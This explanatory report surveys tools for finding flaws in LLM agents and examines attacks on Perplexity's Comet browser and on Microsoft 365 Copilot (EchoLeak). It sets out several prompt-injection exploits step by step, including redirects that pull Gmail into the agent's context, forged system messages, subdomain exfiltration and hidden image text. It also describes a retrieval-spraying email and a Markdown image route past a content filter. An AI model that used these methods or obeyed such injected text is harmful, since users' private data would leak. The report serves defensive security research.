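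Recall rose most for flaws that look similar wherever they occur, such as careless handling of symbolic links (files that point to another location). An agent may confirm that a path lies inside its permitted folder and then follow a link that leads outside it. Semgrep found none of the 15 symbolic-link flaws with its standard rules and 13 with ClawAudit. Incomplete blocklists were harder to detect, and even CodeQL with ClawAudit found only 8 of 16. Code with an incomplete list looks just like code with a complete one, so a rule can detect the flaw only if it specifies what the list should contain.

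These recall figures are probably too favourable to ClawAudit. Zhang and colleagues counted a flaw as found if the analyser raised an alert in any file that the fix later changed. They chose this rule because fixes often move code around, but it also counts alerts about unrelated problems in those files. With ClawAudit added, each analyser raised roughly one alert for every four or five files in the current repository, so a fix that touches several files has a fair chance of including one with an irrelevant alert. The standard CodeQL queries raised only 216 alerts across the whole repository, so the lenient scoring could inflate their recall far less.

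The test setup also limited the standard CodeQL queries. Each test gave the analysers only the files that the fix had changed, but many of CodeQL's queries trace data from a source to a sink. If the source was in another file, the query could not find the path. When CodeQL was given the whole repository, 21 of its 104 standard queries, including the one for command injection, did not finish within four hours.

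### Why so much manual triage remained

Every item in the benchmark contains a real flaw, so it can measure how many known flaws the rules find but not how many false alarms they raise. To estimate the false alarms, the team ran both versions of ClawAudit on OpenClaw's code as of 5 June 2026. Outside test files, the Semgrep version raised 3,473 alerts and the CodeQL version 3,756. One reviewer examined 25 alerts from each version. In each sample, only three pointed to code that had the flaw the rule described, a precision of 12%.

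At that rate a reviewer would read about eight alerts for each correct one. If each alert took five minutes, reviewing the Semgrep list alone would take about seven working weeks. Even a correct alert only means the code matches a dangerous pattern, and somebody still has to work out whether an attacker can exploit it.

The true precision may be lower than 12%, because the team sampled across rules instead of in proportion to the number of alerts. All six correct alerts in the sample came from narrow rules, not from the broad rules that raised the most alerts. One of those broad rules flags code that builds a file path from user input without checking that the path stays inside the permitted folder.

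Zhang and colleagues trace the false alarms to three features of the rules. Most rules classify a value as attacker-controlled based on the variable's name, so they flag a variable called "filename" or "input" even if its value comes from the operator's own settings. The rules also search for a protective check in the same function, but programmers often put such checks in a separate helper module. Finally, the team deliberately made the rules broad to miss few flaws.

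In the first two, the rule matched the right code shape but lacked the context of where the value came from and what had already happened to it. Zhang and colleagues recommend running the narrow rules first and combining the broad ones with taint analysis or another way of judging meaning.

### DryRun's 80% figure

DryRun Security, the code-review vendor whose chief executive set out the idea of contextual security analysis, claims that traditional scanners miss 80% of LLM-specific risks. The claim rests on DryRun's own assessment of products it competes with. An outsider would need to know which scanners the company assessed, on what code and against which list of risks to check it. The 80% could refer to individual flaws or to categories of risk, such as eight of the ten on a list like OWASP's. These differ because a scanner can have rules for a category and still miss most of the flaws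 in it.

The figures from OpenClawBench are similar. On the later advisories, standard Semgrep missed 78.3% of the flaws and standard CodeQL missed 86.2%. Together, they would still have missed 68.7%. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, found a similar result on a much smaller benchmark of agent code and settings, where Semgrep missed 32 of 42 flaws.

So 80% is a believable miss rate for scanners with their standard rules, but it is weaker support for buying a new kind of scanner. Most of the OpenClaw flaws are not specific to LLMs. The largest groups are 77 authorisation bypasses, 31 cases of file paths that escape their folder, and 30 command injections, all of which have been found in web applications for decades. The same two traditional analysers also found most of the flaws once somebody wrote suitable rules for them. Their main gap was knowledge of how agents are built,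 and the rules that supplied it also produced thousands of false alarms. Neither benchmark included DryRun's product, so neither shows whether it would miss fewer flaws or raise fewer alarms.

### A path from the model to the shell

Suppose the email assistant gets a new tool that counts the lines in an attachment. The developer writes this:

```python
reply = model.ask(conversation)              # SOURCE: text the model wrote
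name = reply["attachment"]

# MISSING CHECK: is this one of the user's attachments?
subprocess.run("wc -l " + name, shell=True)  # SINK: a shell runs this text
```

The developer expects the model to return a file name like "report.txt". The last line joins that name to a command and passes the result to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. In a shell, certain punctuation marks separate commands. If a stranger's email causes the model to return a name containing such punctuation followed by a second command, the shell runs both commands with the employee's permissions.

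This is the same mistake as SQL injection, and it has a similar remedy:

```python
if name not in attachments:
    raise ValueError("unknown attachment")
subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", "--", name])
```

The program now passes the command and the name as separate items and doesn't use a shell, so punctuation in the name has no special meaning. The two hyphens mark whatever follows as a file name, not an option. The check above them is still necessary, because without it the model could run the tool on any file on the computer. An injected email may still manipulate the model, but the worst it can cause through this tool is a line count for the wrong attachment.

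*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes three agent tools that make the same command call. The first puts the agent's input straight into the command. The second replaces the input with a fixed value before the call, so an attacker has no influence. The third checks the input against a list of permitted values. A rule that looks only for a shell call would flag the first tool, but it would also flag many harmless programs. A reviewer can only tell the three tools apart by following the data.

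### Tracing what the model returns

Ordinary taint analysis tracks data from a standard list of untrusted sources, such as the contents of a web request. Unless someone adds the model's reply to that list, the analyser treats `reply` as trustworthy. Researchers have addressed this problem in several ways since 2023.

LLMSmith, from that year, searched an application's code for chains of function calls that begin at a function users can reach and end at one that can execute code. It then tested applications with prompts. Its evaluation covered 11 frameworks and 50 applications. But finding such a chain doesn't prove that an attacker's text travels along it. The chains are also hard to recover in Python, because agents often pick a tool while running and call it through a generic name, so the code doesn't show which function comes next.

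Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025), ran the agents instead. Their tool, AgentFuzz, is a fuzzer, a program that tries many generated inputs in search of one that causes a fault. Traditional fuzzers change inputs a few bytes at a time, which is of little use when the input is an English request. AgentFuzz works as follows:

1. It finds chains of calls that end at a dangerous function, such as one that executes code or queries a database.
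2. A language model reads the names of the classes and methods in the chain and writes a request likely to make the agent use that tool.
3. AgentFuzz sends the request and scores it by how close the program came to the dangerous function and how well the wording fits the tool's purpose.
4. It rewrites the most promising requests, changing either the task or the value that the tool will receive.
5. A preset test decides whether the dangerous function did what an attacker would want.

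AgentFuzz tested 20 open-source agents with web interfaces and found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of them. One popular agent had a search tool that looked for a marker word in its input and ran part of the text after it as Python code. The project has since patched that flaw. All 34 flaws were exploitable, so AgentFuzz's precision was 100%, which the team puts at 33 times that of LLMSmith. That would mean about 3% of LLMSmith's reports in the comparison were correct.

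AgentFuzz is precise because it reports only the vulnerabilities it has triggered. But it has to install and run every agent, and it cannot detect vulnerabilities on paths that its requests do not reach.

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to reading code, but treats the model's output as the source. The tool recognises calls to 49 standard model interfaces and 48 third-party gateways, and uses a language model to identify developers' own wrappers around them. It then traces the output to any of 236 functions that run commands, access files, query databases or contact other machines. In the example above, it would start at `model.ask` and report the path to `subprocess.run`.

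To cut false positives, TaintP2X has a language model review each path. The model discards a path if the prompt is fixed text that no user can influence, or if the program properly checks the output along the path. ClawAudit used rules that looked for familiar function names to make the same judgement. A language model can recognise a check with an unfamiliar name, but it can also accept an inadequate check and so discard a path that contains a real flaw.

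TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws, compared with 17 for LLMSmith and 7 for AgentFuzz. Much of the difference arose because the two older tools could not set up and run many of the applications. TaintP2X doesn't need to set up or run them, so He and colleagues could also scan 4,772 repositories. They reported 101 paths in 75 of them, and 74 of those paths led to running commands or code. Developers have confirmed seven as vulnerabilities and fixed five. The status of the other 94 is uncertain, because developers may have rejected those reports or not answered them.

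### Reading more than the code

All these tools look for one path at a time from a source to a sink in ordinary code. Agents also have weaknesses in their settings. Many connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A short configuration file determines which servers the agent trusts and which folders those servers may open.

Zhang, Nian and Zhao's tool, Agent Audit, examines these files along with Python code. Its 57 rules include checks for overly broad file access, unverified servers and misleading tool descriptions. Each alert has a confidence score, which starts at 0.90 if the flaw is in a function that the model can call and at 0.55 if it is elsewhere. The 0.90 score falls to a fifth of its value if the program sanitises the input. Agent Audit hides any alert that scores below 0.30.

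The line-counting tool would therefore start with a score of 0.90. Safely quoting the attachment's name for the shell would lower the score to 0.18 and hide the alert, which is reasonable. But the tool also counts Python's `isinstance()`, a type check, as sanitisation. With these numbers, a line checking that the name is text would also hide the alert, without stopping the attack.

On its own benchmark of 42 flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised 6 false alarms, while Semgrep found 10 and raised none. The benchmark favors Agent Audit because ten of the flaws are in MCP configuration and twelve are exposed credentials, areas where Semgrep's rules found almost nothing. Agent Audit also traces data only within a single function, so its taint analysis would lose the path if the developer moved the `subprocess.run` line into a helper function.

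### Drawing the whole agent as a graph

Some dangerous paths never appear in the code as one function calling another. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program with a research agent that can search the web and an operations agent that can send email. The program lists the operations agent as one the research agent may hand a task to, and the two share a memory. No line of the developer's code passes a web page to the email tool, but the framework the program runs on will do so if the model decides to hand over a task. The approval the program requires before sending an email is also just a setting on the tool.

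Their analyser, AgentFlow, turns such a program into a graph. The nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, memories and control policies such as approval rules. The edges show which parts belong together, which agent can call or hand over to which, and where information can flow. The team specified the meaning of 143 constructs from five popular agent frameworks, so a handover in one framework and a workflow step in another can produce the same kind of edge.

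A reviewer can query the graph for risky tools. AgentFlow's query finds every combination of a prompt, an agent and a sensitive tool in which text from the prompt can reach the agent, the agent can invoke the tool, and the agent supplies the values that the tool will use. The query as defined does not exclude tools that require approval, so a reviewer must check the reported path for an approval requirement. The graph includes any such requirement, which a rule that matched only the email tool would miss.

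Wang and colleagues ran this query on 5,399 open-source projects and found risks in 238 of them, or 4.4%. Two of the researchers checked 100 reports and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path was real but AgentFlow overestimated the danger of the tool at the end, for example when a database query was read-only. They also examined 100 unflagged agents with powerful tools and found nine missed risks. Most involved custom code that the framework descriptions did not cover. For the same reason, AgentFlow's scope excludes finished agent products such as OpenClaw, which do not build their agents with one of these frameworks.

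Two tools can also be harmless separately but leak a secret together. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that fetches news and another that saves the user's preferences. The news tool uses a secret token to log in to its provider, and keeps a copy in a store that both tools share. The preferences tool sends the entire store to its own server. If a user asks for the news and later saves a preference, the preferences tool sends the token to a company that has no use for it, even if nobody has injected anything.

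Their analyser, ACaM, finds the leak by labelling every channel through which data can move as public, internal or secret. The token starts as secret and the shared store as internal. When ACaM finds that the news tool writes the token into the store, it relabels the store as secret. The preferences tool then counts as reading a secret. Because that tool sends the store to an outside server, the graph contains a complete path from the token to that server.

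Both tools send the token to an outside server, but only the news provider needs it, and the data flow does not show this. ACaM uses a language model to judge purpose, but does not let the model overrule anything that static analysis has established. On 24 agents whose capabilities the researchers had labelled by hand, ACaM scored 0.983 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.934 for its static analysis alone and 0.814 for language models alone.

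The team also planted leaks in copies of real agents and tested whether each method could reconstruct them. Language models usually identified the secret and where it leaked, but failed to give the full chain of steps in 40% of cases, compared with 7% for ACaM. The standard analysers did far worse than either because they do not represent a model choosing between tools.

ACaM then reported 1,920 risky paths in 43 unmodified agents. Of these paths, 1,692 let outside content reach the model. Almost any useful agent has some of these, since reading outside content is often its job, so the count is little help in identifying unsafe agents. Santra and colleagues confirmed by hand that all 123 paths rated critical exist in the code, and they built working attacks for ten findings. Six of the ten let an attacker run code of their choice. In two of those six, the agent loads a tampered file at start-up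 and runs the attacker's code before the model makes any decision, so a better-trained model would not help.

### From a suspicious path to a working attack

A path in a graph is still only a possibility, as Cui's tool, AgentSecGraph, shows. Despite the paper's title, the tool starts from a fixed list of sensitive operations, as the other tools do. For each operation, it adds evidence of where the input comes from, which trust boundary the input crosses and what checks surround the operation.

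AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 agent projects. It could trace an agent-related or outside input to 41% of them and found signs of a protective check for 13%. Cui then reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another awaited disclosure, and existing safeguards contained the other 20. These results suggest why a list of dangerous operations produces so many false alarms, although the 22 behaviours were not a random sample.

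Cui's main comparison is less informative. Across nine cases, the full graph preserved 91.1% of the relevant context, while a bare list of operations preserved 20%. The graph was designed to record inputs and safeguards, so it will naturally score well on a test of whether it records them. The test did not measure whether reviewers find more flaws when they use the graph.

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to choose tests for a running agent. The tool first maps the agent's components, known weaknesses and built-in safeguards. It then picks paths from an outside input to a sensitive operation, and a language model writes a conversation of up to five turns intended to lead the agent along each path. The tool reports a flaw only if the agent actually does something it shouldn't.

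AgentLens followed 70 paths in five widely used coding agents and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, taking about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of them are now listed in the public CVE catalogue. The researchers also compared AgentLens with two earlier tools, AgentFuzz and Agent Audit. In Langflow, a program for building agents, AgentLens found 11 flaws, AgentFuzz found 3 and Agent Audit found none. In the coding agent Aider, AgentLens found 8, AgentFuzz found none and Agent Audit found 3. AgentFuzz had identified 171 chains of calls in Aider, but none of its 30 test messages reached a dangerous function. AgentFuzz tests with single messages, and some of Aider's operations become available only after earlier steps in a task.

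One of the Aider flaws illustrates both the method and its limits. A project's README file gives the address of an internal cloud service as the location of some documentation. Aider asks the user to confirm before fetching a web address but doesn't check whether the address is internal, so it sends the request. The missing check is a flaw. But AgentLens also wrote the user's side of the conversation, in which the user asks Aider to fetch that address, so the test doesn't show that the README could cause the request by itself.

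Lv and colleagues also tested AgentLens on 20 known vulnerabilities in a March 2026 version of OpenClaw. It found 15 with no false alarms, while its underlying language model alone found at most two in any of three attempts. The 75% recall looks the same as that of CodeQL with ClawAudit, but AgentLens had to trigger each flaw, while ClawAudit needed only an alert in the right file. The AgentLens sample is also much smaller, and the researchers chose vulnerabilities they could reproduce, which favours a tool that works by reproducing them.

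## Mapping trust boundaries: the audit of the Comet browser

A reviewer can find some of an agent's most dangerous paths by listing its tools and diagramming where each one moves data. The security consultancy Trail of Bits used this method in April 2025, when the AI search company Perplexity hired it to test Comet before launch. Comet is an agentic browser, a web browser with a built-in agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. The firm published its account in February 2026 as *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*.

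Cookies make a browser a risky place to run an agent. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small token that the browser sends with every later request in place of a password. Comet's agent used the same browser as the user, so websites treated the agent's requests as the user's. It could open the user's Gmail without knowing the password.

### Two trust zones and a list of tools

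Trail of Bits used its own threat-modelling process, TRAIL, whereas the OpenClaw researchers worked from STRIDE's list of threats. Trail of Bits divided Comet into two primary trust zones: the user's computer, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions. It then looked at the tools that moved data between these zones, including those that fetched the contents of a web address, controlled the browser and searched the browsing history.

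The fetch tool brings in text from any page, including pages written by strangers and pages that only the logged-in user can see. The browser-control tool can open any address, and an address can carry data because the browser sends all of it to the server. Each tool has an ordinary use, but together they form a path from a hostile page to the agent, then to Gmail, and then to a server the attacker owns. The reviewers still had to find out whether text on a page could make the agent follow that path.

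It could. Trail of Bits built several exploits, each of which began with a user asking for a summary of a page the attacker controlled and ended with the user's emails on the attacker's server. One of them worked like this:

1. The agent loads the page. Text on it explains that the full article is spread over several other pages on the same site, which the agent must fetch and combine.
2. The agent opens the first of those pages. The attacker's server answers with a redirect, a standard reply that sends a browser on to another address, in this case Gmail.
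3. Gmail recognises the user's cookie and returns the user's email. The agent treats it as the first part of the article.
4. The agent opens the address for combining the parts, with the text of the emails included in that address. The attacker's server records it.

Because of the redirect, the instructions did not have to mention Gmail. A filter searching the page for suspicious requests about email would have found none, and a check on the address the agent was about to open would have found only the attacker's site.

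### Four ways to phrase an injection

The reviewers used four techniques to get the agent to follow an attacker's instructions on a web page. The first presented the instructions as directions for summarising, which the agent often followed because the user had asked for a summary. The second presented them as a security measure, such as a test to keep out bots. The other two formatted them to look like a message from the system or from the user.

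The techniques worked better in combination. In one exploit, a forged user message on the first page gave the agent permission to share personal information with the attacker's site. The message also sent the agent to a second page, where the summarising instructions used that permission.

The reviewers had made several typos in a fake system warning, and the exploit worked only because of them. When the reviewers corrected the typos, the agent identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. A tester who had spelled everything correctly the first time might have concluded that the agent was safe from fake warnings, so a failed injection is weak evidence that the attack path is closed.

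### Four kinds of violation

The two-zone map puts all the user's browsing in one zone, so it does not show the harmful step, which is moving one website's data to another website's owner. It does show email leaving the user's computer for Perplexity's servers, but that also happens when a user asks a legitimate question about their inbox.

The firm's more general model, in Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, does. It draws on tests of several agentic browsers, which the firm left unnamed because their makers declined coordinated disclosure. The model has four trust zones: the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state; third-party servers, mainly those running the model; browsing origins, with each website as a separate zone; and the external network, which includes anything an attacker controls. Data can cross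 between them in four unwanted ways:

| Violation | What happens | Step in the Comet attack |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted content enters the chat context | The agent loads the attacker's page |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a website or the browsing history enters the chat context | The redirect brings the user's emails into the conversation |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the chat context changes something on a website or in the browser | None |
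| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat context leaves in an outside request | The agent opens an address that contains the emails |

INJECTION alone can make an agent give false answers. Trail of Bits used a doctored document to make one browser's agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. If CTX_OUT is also present, an attacker can steal the conversation, and adding CTX_IN lets the attacker steal data from any site where the user is logged in.

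REV_CTX_IN was not needed for the Comet exploits, but it can do harm even if the agent steals nothing. In another test, while summarising a hostile page, the agent opened a link that logged the user in to the attacker's account. A user who did not notice might then have typed private information into that account.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Three of the violations correspond to the parts of the lethal trifecta in Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): CTX_IN to private data, INJECTION to untrusted content and CTX_OUT to external communication. Comet combined all three whenever a logged-in user asked it about a stranger's page. But the trifecta covers only data theft, so it leaves out REV_CTX_IN. An agent that could not send data anywhere would fall outside the rule, even if a hostile page could manipulate it into deleting files.

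Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case because its third property is broader. Meta labels the properties A (processing untrustworthy inputs), B (accessing sensitive systems or private data) and C (changing state or communicating externally).

Meta's examples suggest two ways to keep a browser like Comet within the rule's limit. A research assistant can keep A and C if it runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions. In the Comet attack, the redirect would then have led to Gmail's login page. Trail of Bits recommends the same isolation as a short-term measure, but acknowledges that it removes much of the convenience people want from these browsers. A travel assistant can keep A and B if a person confirms each action and the assistant opens only addresses from trusted sources, never ones it builds itself. That would have stopped the final step of the Comet attack, since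 the agent built the address containing the emails. Removing A would mean reading only trusted pages, which is hardly practical for a web browser.

Both rules are easy to apply before launch because they require only a list of what the agent can do. The four violations take more work to apply, but they show which step of an attack a particular fix would remove. This matters because vendors have usually responded to such attacks by blocking the route through which data leaves, as Willison notes, and these routes are hard to block. Trail of Bits got around a list of approved sites by having the agent look up a non-existent subdomain of one of them, with the stolen data in the subdomain's name. Anyone monitoring unencrypted address lookups could have read the data.

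### A same-origin rule for agents

Browsers already keep websites apart with the same-origin policy, which prevents a script on a page from one origin from reading data from another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an origin is the combination of an address's scheme (such as https), host name and port number, so example.com and www.example.com are different origins. The policy did not stop the Comet attack because no script read anything across origins. The agent opened Gmail as the user might have done, and then carried the text to the attacker's site.

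Trail of Bits proposes extending the policy to agents. The browser would list the origin of every page and attachment the agent has loaded in a conversation, and the length of the list would determine which requests the agent could make.

| Origins in the conversation | Requests allowed | Effect on the Comet attack | Example of a useful task it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | The agent loads the attacker's page | None |
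| One | Only to that origin | The agent can fetch more of the attacker's pages, but not Gmail | Comparing a price with a second shop's |
| Several | None | An agent that already has the emails cannot send them | Opening a result from a web search |

The rule would block the attack at the CTX_IN step if the browser checks redirects. If it checked only the address that the agent first requested, the redirect would still bring the emails into the conversation. The conversation would then contain two origins, so the rule would block the request that sends the emails to the attacker.

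The last row of the table follows from how the firm treats web search. A results page contains text from many sites, so it counts as several origins, and the agent may search only when the list is empty. After one search, it could summarise the results but not open any of them. Each attached file also counts as its own origin, so attaching one PDF would leave the agent unable to visit any website.

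The rule also leaves a gap because the list covers pages and attachments but not what the user typed. If a user mentions a medical condition and then asks for a summary of a hostile page, the page's origin is the only one on the list, so the agent may send it requests that could contain the condition.

A larger gap is theft within a single site. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on an invented social network in which a malicious direct message made the agent copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile, all on one origin. The attack succeeded in all 25 runs against SOPGuard, a defence by Wang and colleagues that also compares origins, and Trail of Bits' rule would have allowed it too. The firm's own tests included a similar theft from Instagram, where a malicious message could make the agent send the user's data back through the chat.

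SOPGuard is more lenient than the Trail of Bits proposal. It labels data with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes that data to a different origin. On Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, it eliminated unauthorised transfers between sites and added 2% to 6% to the running time. But it can ask users too often. In another of Zverev and colleagues' tests, the agent had to look up a speaker's regular price on one site to verify a discount advertised on another. SOPGuard interrupted all 25 runs, with 33 requests in total, although the agent only needed to transfer the product's name. Zverev and colleagues built both the tests and a competing defence, which tracks labels on individual parts of a page, but these two examples follow directly from how an origin-based rule works.

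Google's Chrome uses a looser version. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Chrome's agents need to collect ingredients on one site and fill a shopping cart on another. For each task, a separate component that never sees web content decides which origins are relevant. The design lets the agent only read some of these origins and also click and type on others, although the first release had only the second group. This allows the shopping task and should exclude Gmail when a user asks for a summary of a stranger's page. However, the boundary depends on how well the component judges relevance.

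### What Brave found after launch

On 25 July 2025, three months after the audit, researchers at Brave reported a similar attack to Perplexity. Brave makes a rival browser and was building an agent of its own, but it published the steps and a demonstration. In Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, the instructions are in a Reddit comment, behind a tag that hides spoilers. The user clicks Comet's button to summarise the page, and the agent does the rest:

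1. It reads the comment along with the rest of the page (INJECTION).
2. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads their email address (CTX_IN).
3. It enters the address on a Perplexity login page, which sends a one-time passcode to the user's email (arguably REV_CTX_IN).
4. It opens Gmail and reads the passcode (CTX_IN).
5. It posts the address and the passcode as a reply to the comment (CTX_OUT).

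The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account. This attack was easier to carry out than the ones in the audit because the attacker needed only a Reddit account, not a website or server. The extended same-origin rule would have blocked it at the second step, when the agent left Reddit.

Perplexity deployed a fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, and Brave published its findings a week later. After publication, Brave found that the attack still partly worked and reported it again.

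In October the same researchers, Chaikin and Sahib, described another attack in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. Comet let users take a screenshot and ask about it, so they hid instructions in an image as pale blue text on yellow. A person would hardly notice the text, but Comet extracted it and passed it to the model along with the user's question. A filter on the text of the page would have missed it. Chaikin and Sahib attribute their attacks to a failure to separate the user's request from web content, one of the boundaries Trail of Bits had advised developers to set.

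Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, told Trail of Bits that the audit had helped the company identify and close these gaps before launch. Yet Brave's first attack, like those in the audit, started with a request for a summary, passed through Gmail and ended somewhere the attacker could read. Perplexity's early fixes probably made the audit's techniques less effective but did not block this path.

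### What Perplexity changed

Perplexity later closed at least one attack path completely. In October and November 2025, the security company Zenity reported that a malicious calendar invitation could make Comet read files on the user's computer and send them out. According to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, Perplexity responded by changing the browser's code to block the agent's access to local file addresses. The block works whatever an attacker persuades the model to do. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) reports that Perplexity fixed the underlying problem before Zenity published its findings in March.

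The same invitation could also make Comet open the user's 1Password account, which stores all their other passwords, and send its contents to the attacker. A browser maker can't simply block the 1Password site, because people want to use it. Some protections against this attack work only if users change their settings.

Perplexity has put much of its research into detection. In December 2025 it released BrowseSafe, a model that checks web content for injections before the agent uses it. The company claimed that BrowseSafe detects 91% of attacks, compared with 85% for the much larger GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*. Lasso, another security vendor, soon got 36% of its attempts past the detector with standard techniques, as eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* reports. Perplexity had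 described BrowseSafe as one of several layers, and Tech Defused's *Perplexity launches BrowseSafe benchmark for safer AI browsing* lists the others as limited tool permissions by default and user confirmation for sensitive actions.

Tests in 2026 suggest that these layers did not stop injections from moving data between websites. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) reports that Comet, one of seven agentic browsers examined in January and February, still met the preconditions for stealing data from one site through another if an injection succeeded. Wang and colleagues then tested Comet with injections. They had its agent handle private data on one invented website, then sent it to a second site that contained instructions to reveal the data. When the second site was an imitation Google Form, which an attacker can control entirely, the agent wrote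 the exact data into it in 87 of 90 runs. The rates were lower on imitations of sites such as Reddit, where the attacker controls only a post or a comment.

### Training a detector on real injections

Perplexity's newest research, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), starts from about 1.1 million suspicious pages that a working browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The team came from Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers and included Polley. Three language models classified 58,036 of the pages as containing a real injection. After rewriting private details and discarding flawed pages, the team kept 32,187 and added 6,488 from the earlier BrowseSafe collection. They also made a copy of every page with only the injection removed.

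Each hostile page is paired with a harmless copy that differs only in lacking the injection. Without these pairs, if the hostile examples were mostly forums and the harmless ones mostly news sites, a detector may learn to recognise forums instead of injections. The team trained a small model, BrowseSafe-Guard, to classify each page and to score the hostile version higher than its copy.

BrowseSafe-Guard raised false alarms on 1.35% of harmless pages when it checked them as HTML, the code that browsers receive. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general model in the comparison, did so on 14.32%. If errors were independent, an agent that read 20 harmless pages per task would meet at least one false alarm in 24% of tasks with BrowseSafe-Guard and in 95% with GPT-6 Astra. The test favours BrowseSafe-Guard because it had trained on pages from the same collection, while the general models had only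 written instructions. The collection also began with pages that an existing detector or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged, so it lacks any injections that both missed.

A model's ability to detect an attack also did not ensure that it would resist one. Chen and colleagues had fifteen models carry out tasks on the hostile pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had identified that page as an attack in a separate test. This is a good reason to put a detector in front of the agent rather than rely on the agent's model to notice attacks while it works.

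The team also let an attacking program rewrite failed injections, with up to 64 attempts per task. The original injections had succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against any of seven agents. After rewriting, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, and to 95% against Kimi K2, the least resistant. These agents ran without BrowseSafe-Guard, so the figures don't measure Comet's full defences, but they suggest that tests using the injections now common on the web underestimate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

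### One audit and a changing product

The Trail of Bits audit in April 2025 found the right problem, the same combination of access that Brave and Zenity later exploited. Their attacks came through a comment, a screenshot or an invitation instead of a web page, and targeted different data. More testing before launch would probably have produced more wordings for the attack, but it would not have made a fix that depends on recognising wordings any more durable.

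Vendors often want to see a working injection before they act. OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report on its Atlas browser because it did not include a full end-to-end injection. That standard suits ordinary software, where a suspicious path may prove impossible to exploit, but it suits agents less well because rewritten injections often succeed. If one conversation can include a hostile page, private data and an outside request, the design is flawed even if every injection the reviewer tries fails.

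An audit also covers only the product that exists at the time. Perplexity announced its partnership with 1Password in September 2025, five months after the audit. The integration greatly increased what a successful injection could steal, even though attackers did not need a new kind of injection. Repeating the whole audit for every new feature would take a lot of work. Repeating the threat model takes much less, since the reviewer only has to ask which of the four violations the feature makes possible or worse. For the password manager, the answer would have been CTX_IN, and the audit had already demonstrated INJECTION and CTX_OUT in the browser.

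## A data leak through several small flaws: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that one email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an employee's private data without the employee clicking anything. Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Comet's agent could open any web address, which gave an attacker who manipulated it an obvious way to send data out, but Copilot couldn't even send an email by itself.

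Aim's researchers named the attack EchoLeak, and the flaw's public record is CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim's account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a later academic case study that draws on public information and does not reproduce the attack. Almost all the technical detail therefore comes from Aim, which sells protection against such attacks, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw with an advisory and a fix.

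### From a stranger's email to an image request

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), meaning it searches for relevant text and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. It searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, and the company's internal SharePoint sites. An outsider can't use the company's Copilot but can put text in the employee's mailbox by sending an email.

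The attacker's email has no effect unless Copilot retrieves it, and Copilot retrieves only what seems relevant to the employee's question. An email about one topic would match few questions, so Aim's researchers wrote a long email that repeated their instructions under headings such as staff onboarding and leave of absence. A retrieval system usually splits a long text into passages, so many everyday questions would match at least one of them. Ravia calls this technique "RAG spraying".

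Suppose an employee has been discussing a secret merger with Copilot and then asks about parental leave. The attack works like this:

1. The stranger's email is already in the mailbox. Microsoft's injection classifier has not flagged it, because the instructions seem to address the human recipient and never mention an AI system.
2. Copilot retrieves the company's leave policy and the part of the email about leave. It adds both to a prompt that already contains the conversation about the merger.
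3. The model follows an instruction to pick the most sensitive information in the prompt. It writes the merger details into a web address on the attacker's server and gives that address as the source of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request carries the merger details out through a Microsoft Teams service.

The attacker doesn't need to know that the merger exists, since the model chooses what to steal.

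Getting the data out required two further flaws. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for links, images and headings. A filter removed links and images with outside addresses, but Markdown also allows a label in the text with its address defined further down, much like a footnote. The filter missed this form, while the program that displayed the answer accepted it. An image, unlike a link, needed no click from the employee, because browsers load images automatically.

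The browser still blocked requests to the attacker's server because Copilot's web page had a content security policy that listed the domains from which images could be loaded. The list included SharePoint and Teams. The researchers first found a SharePoint address that would fetch an outside page, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They then found a Teams address that did the same without an invitation. The browser contacted only Microsoft's server, which the policy allowed, and that server passed the private data to the attacker's.

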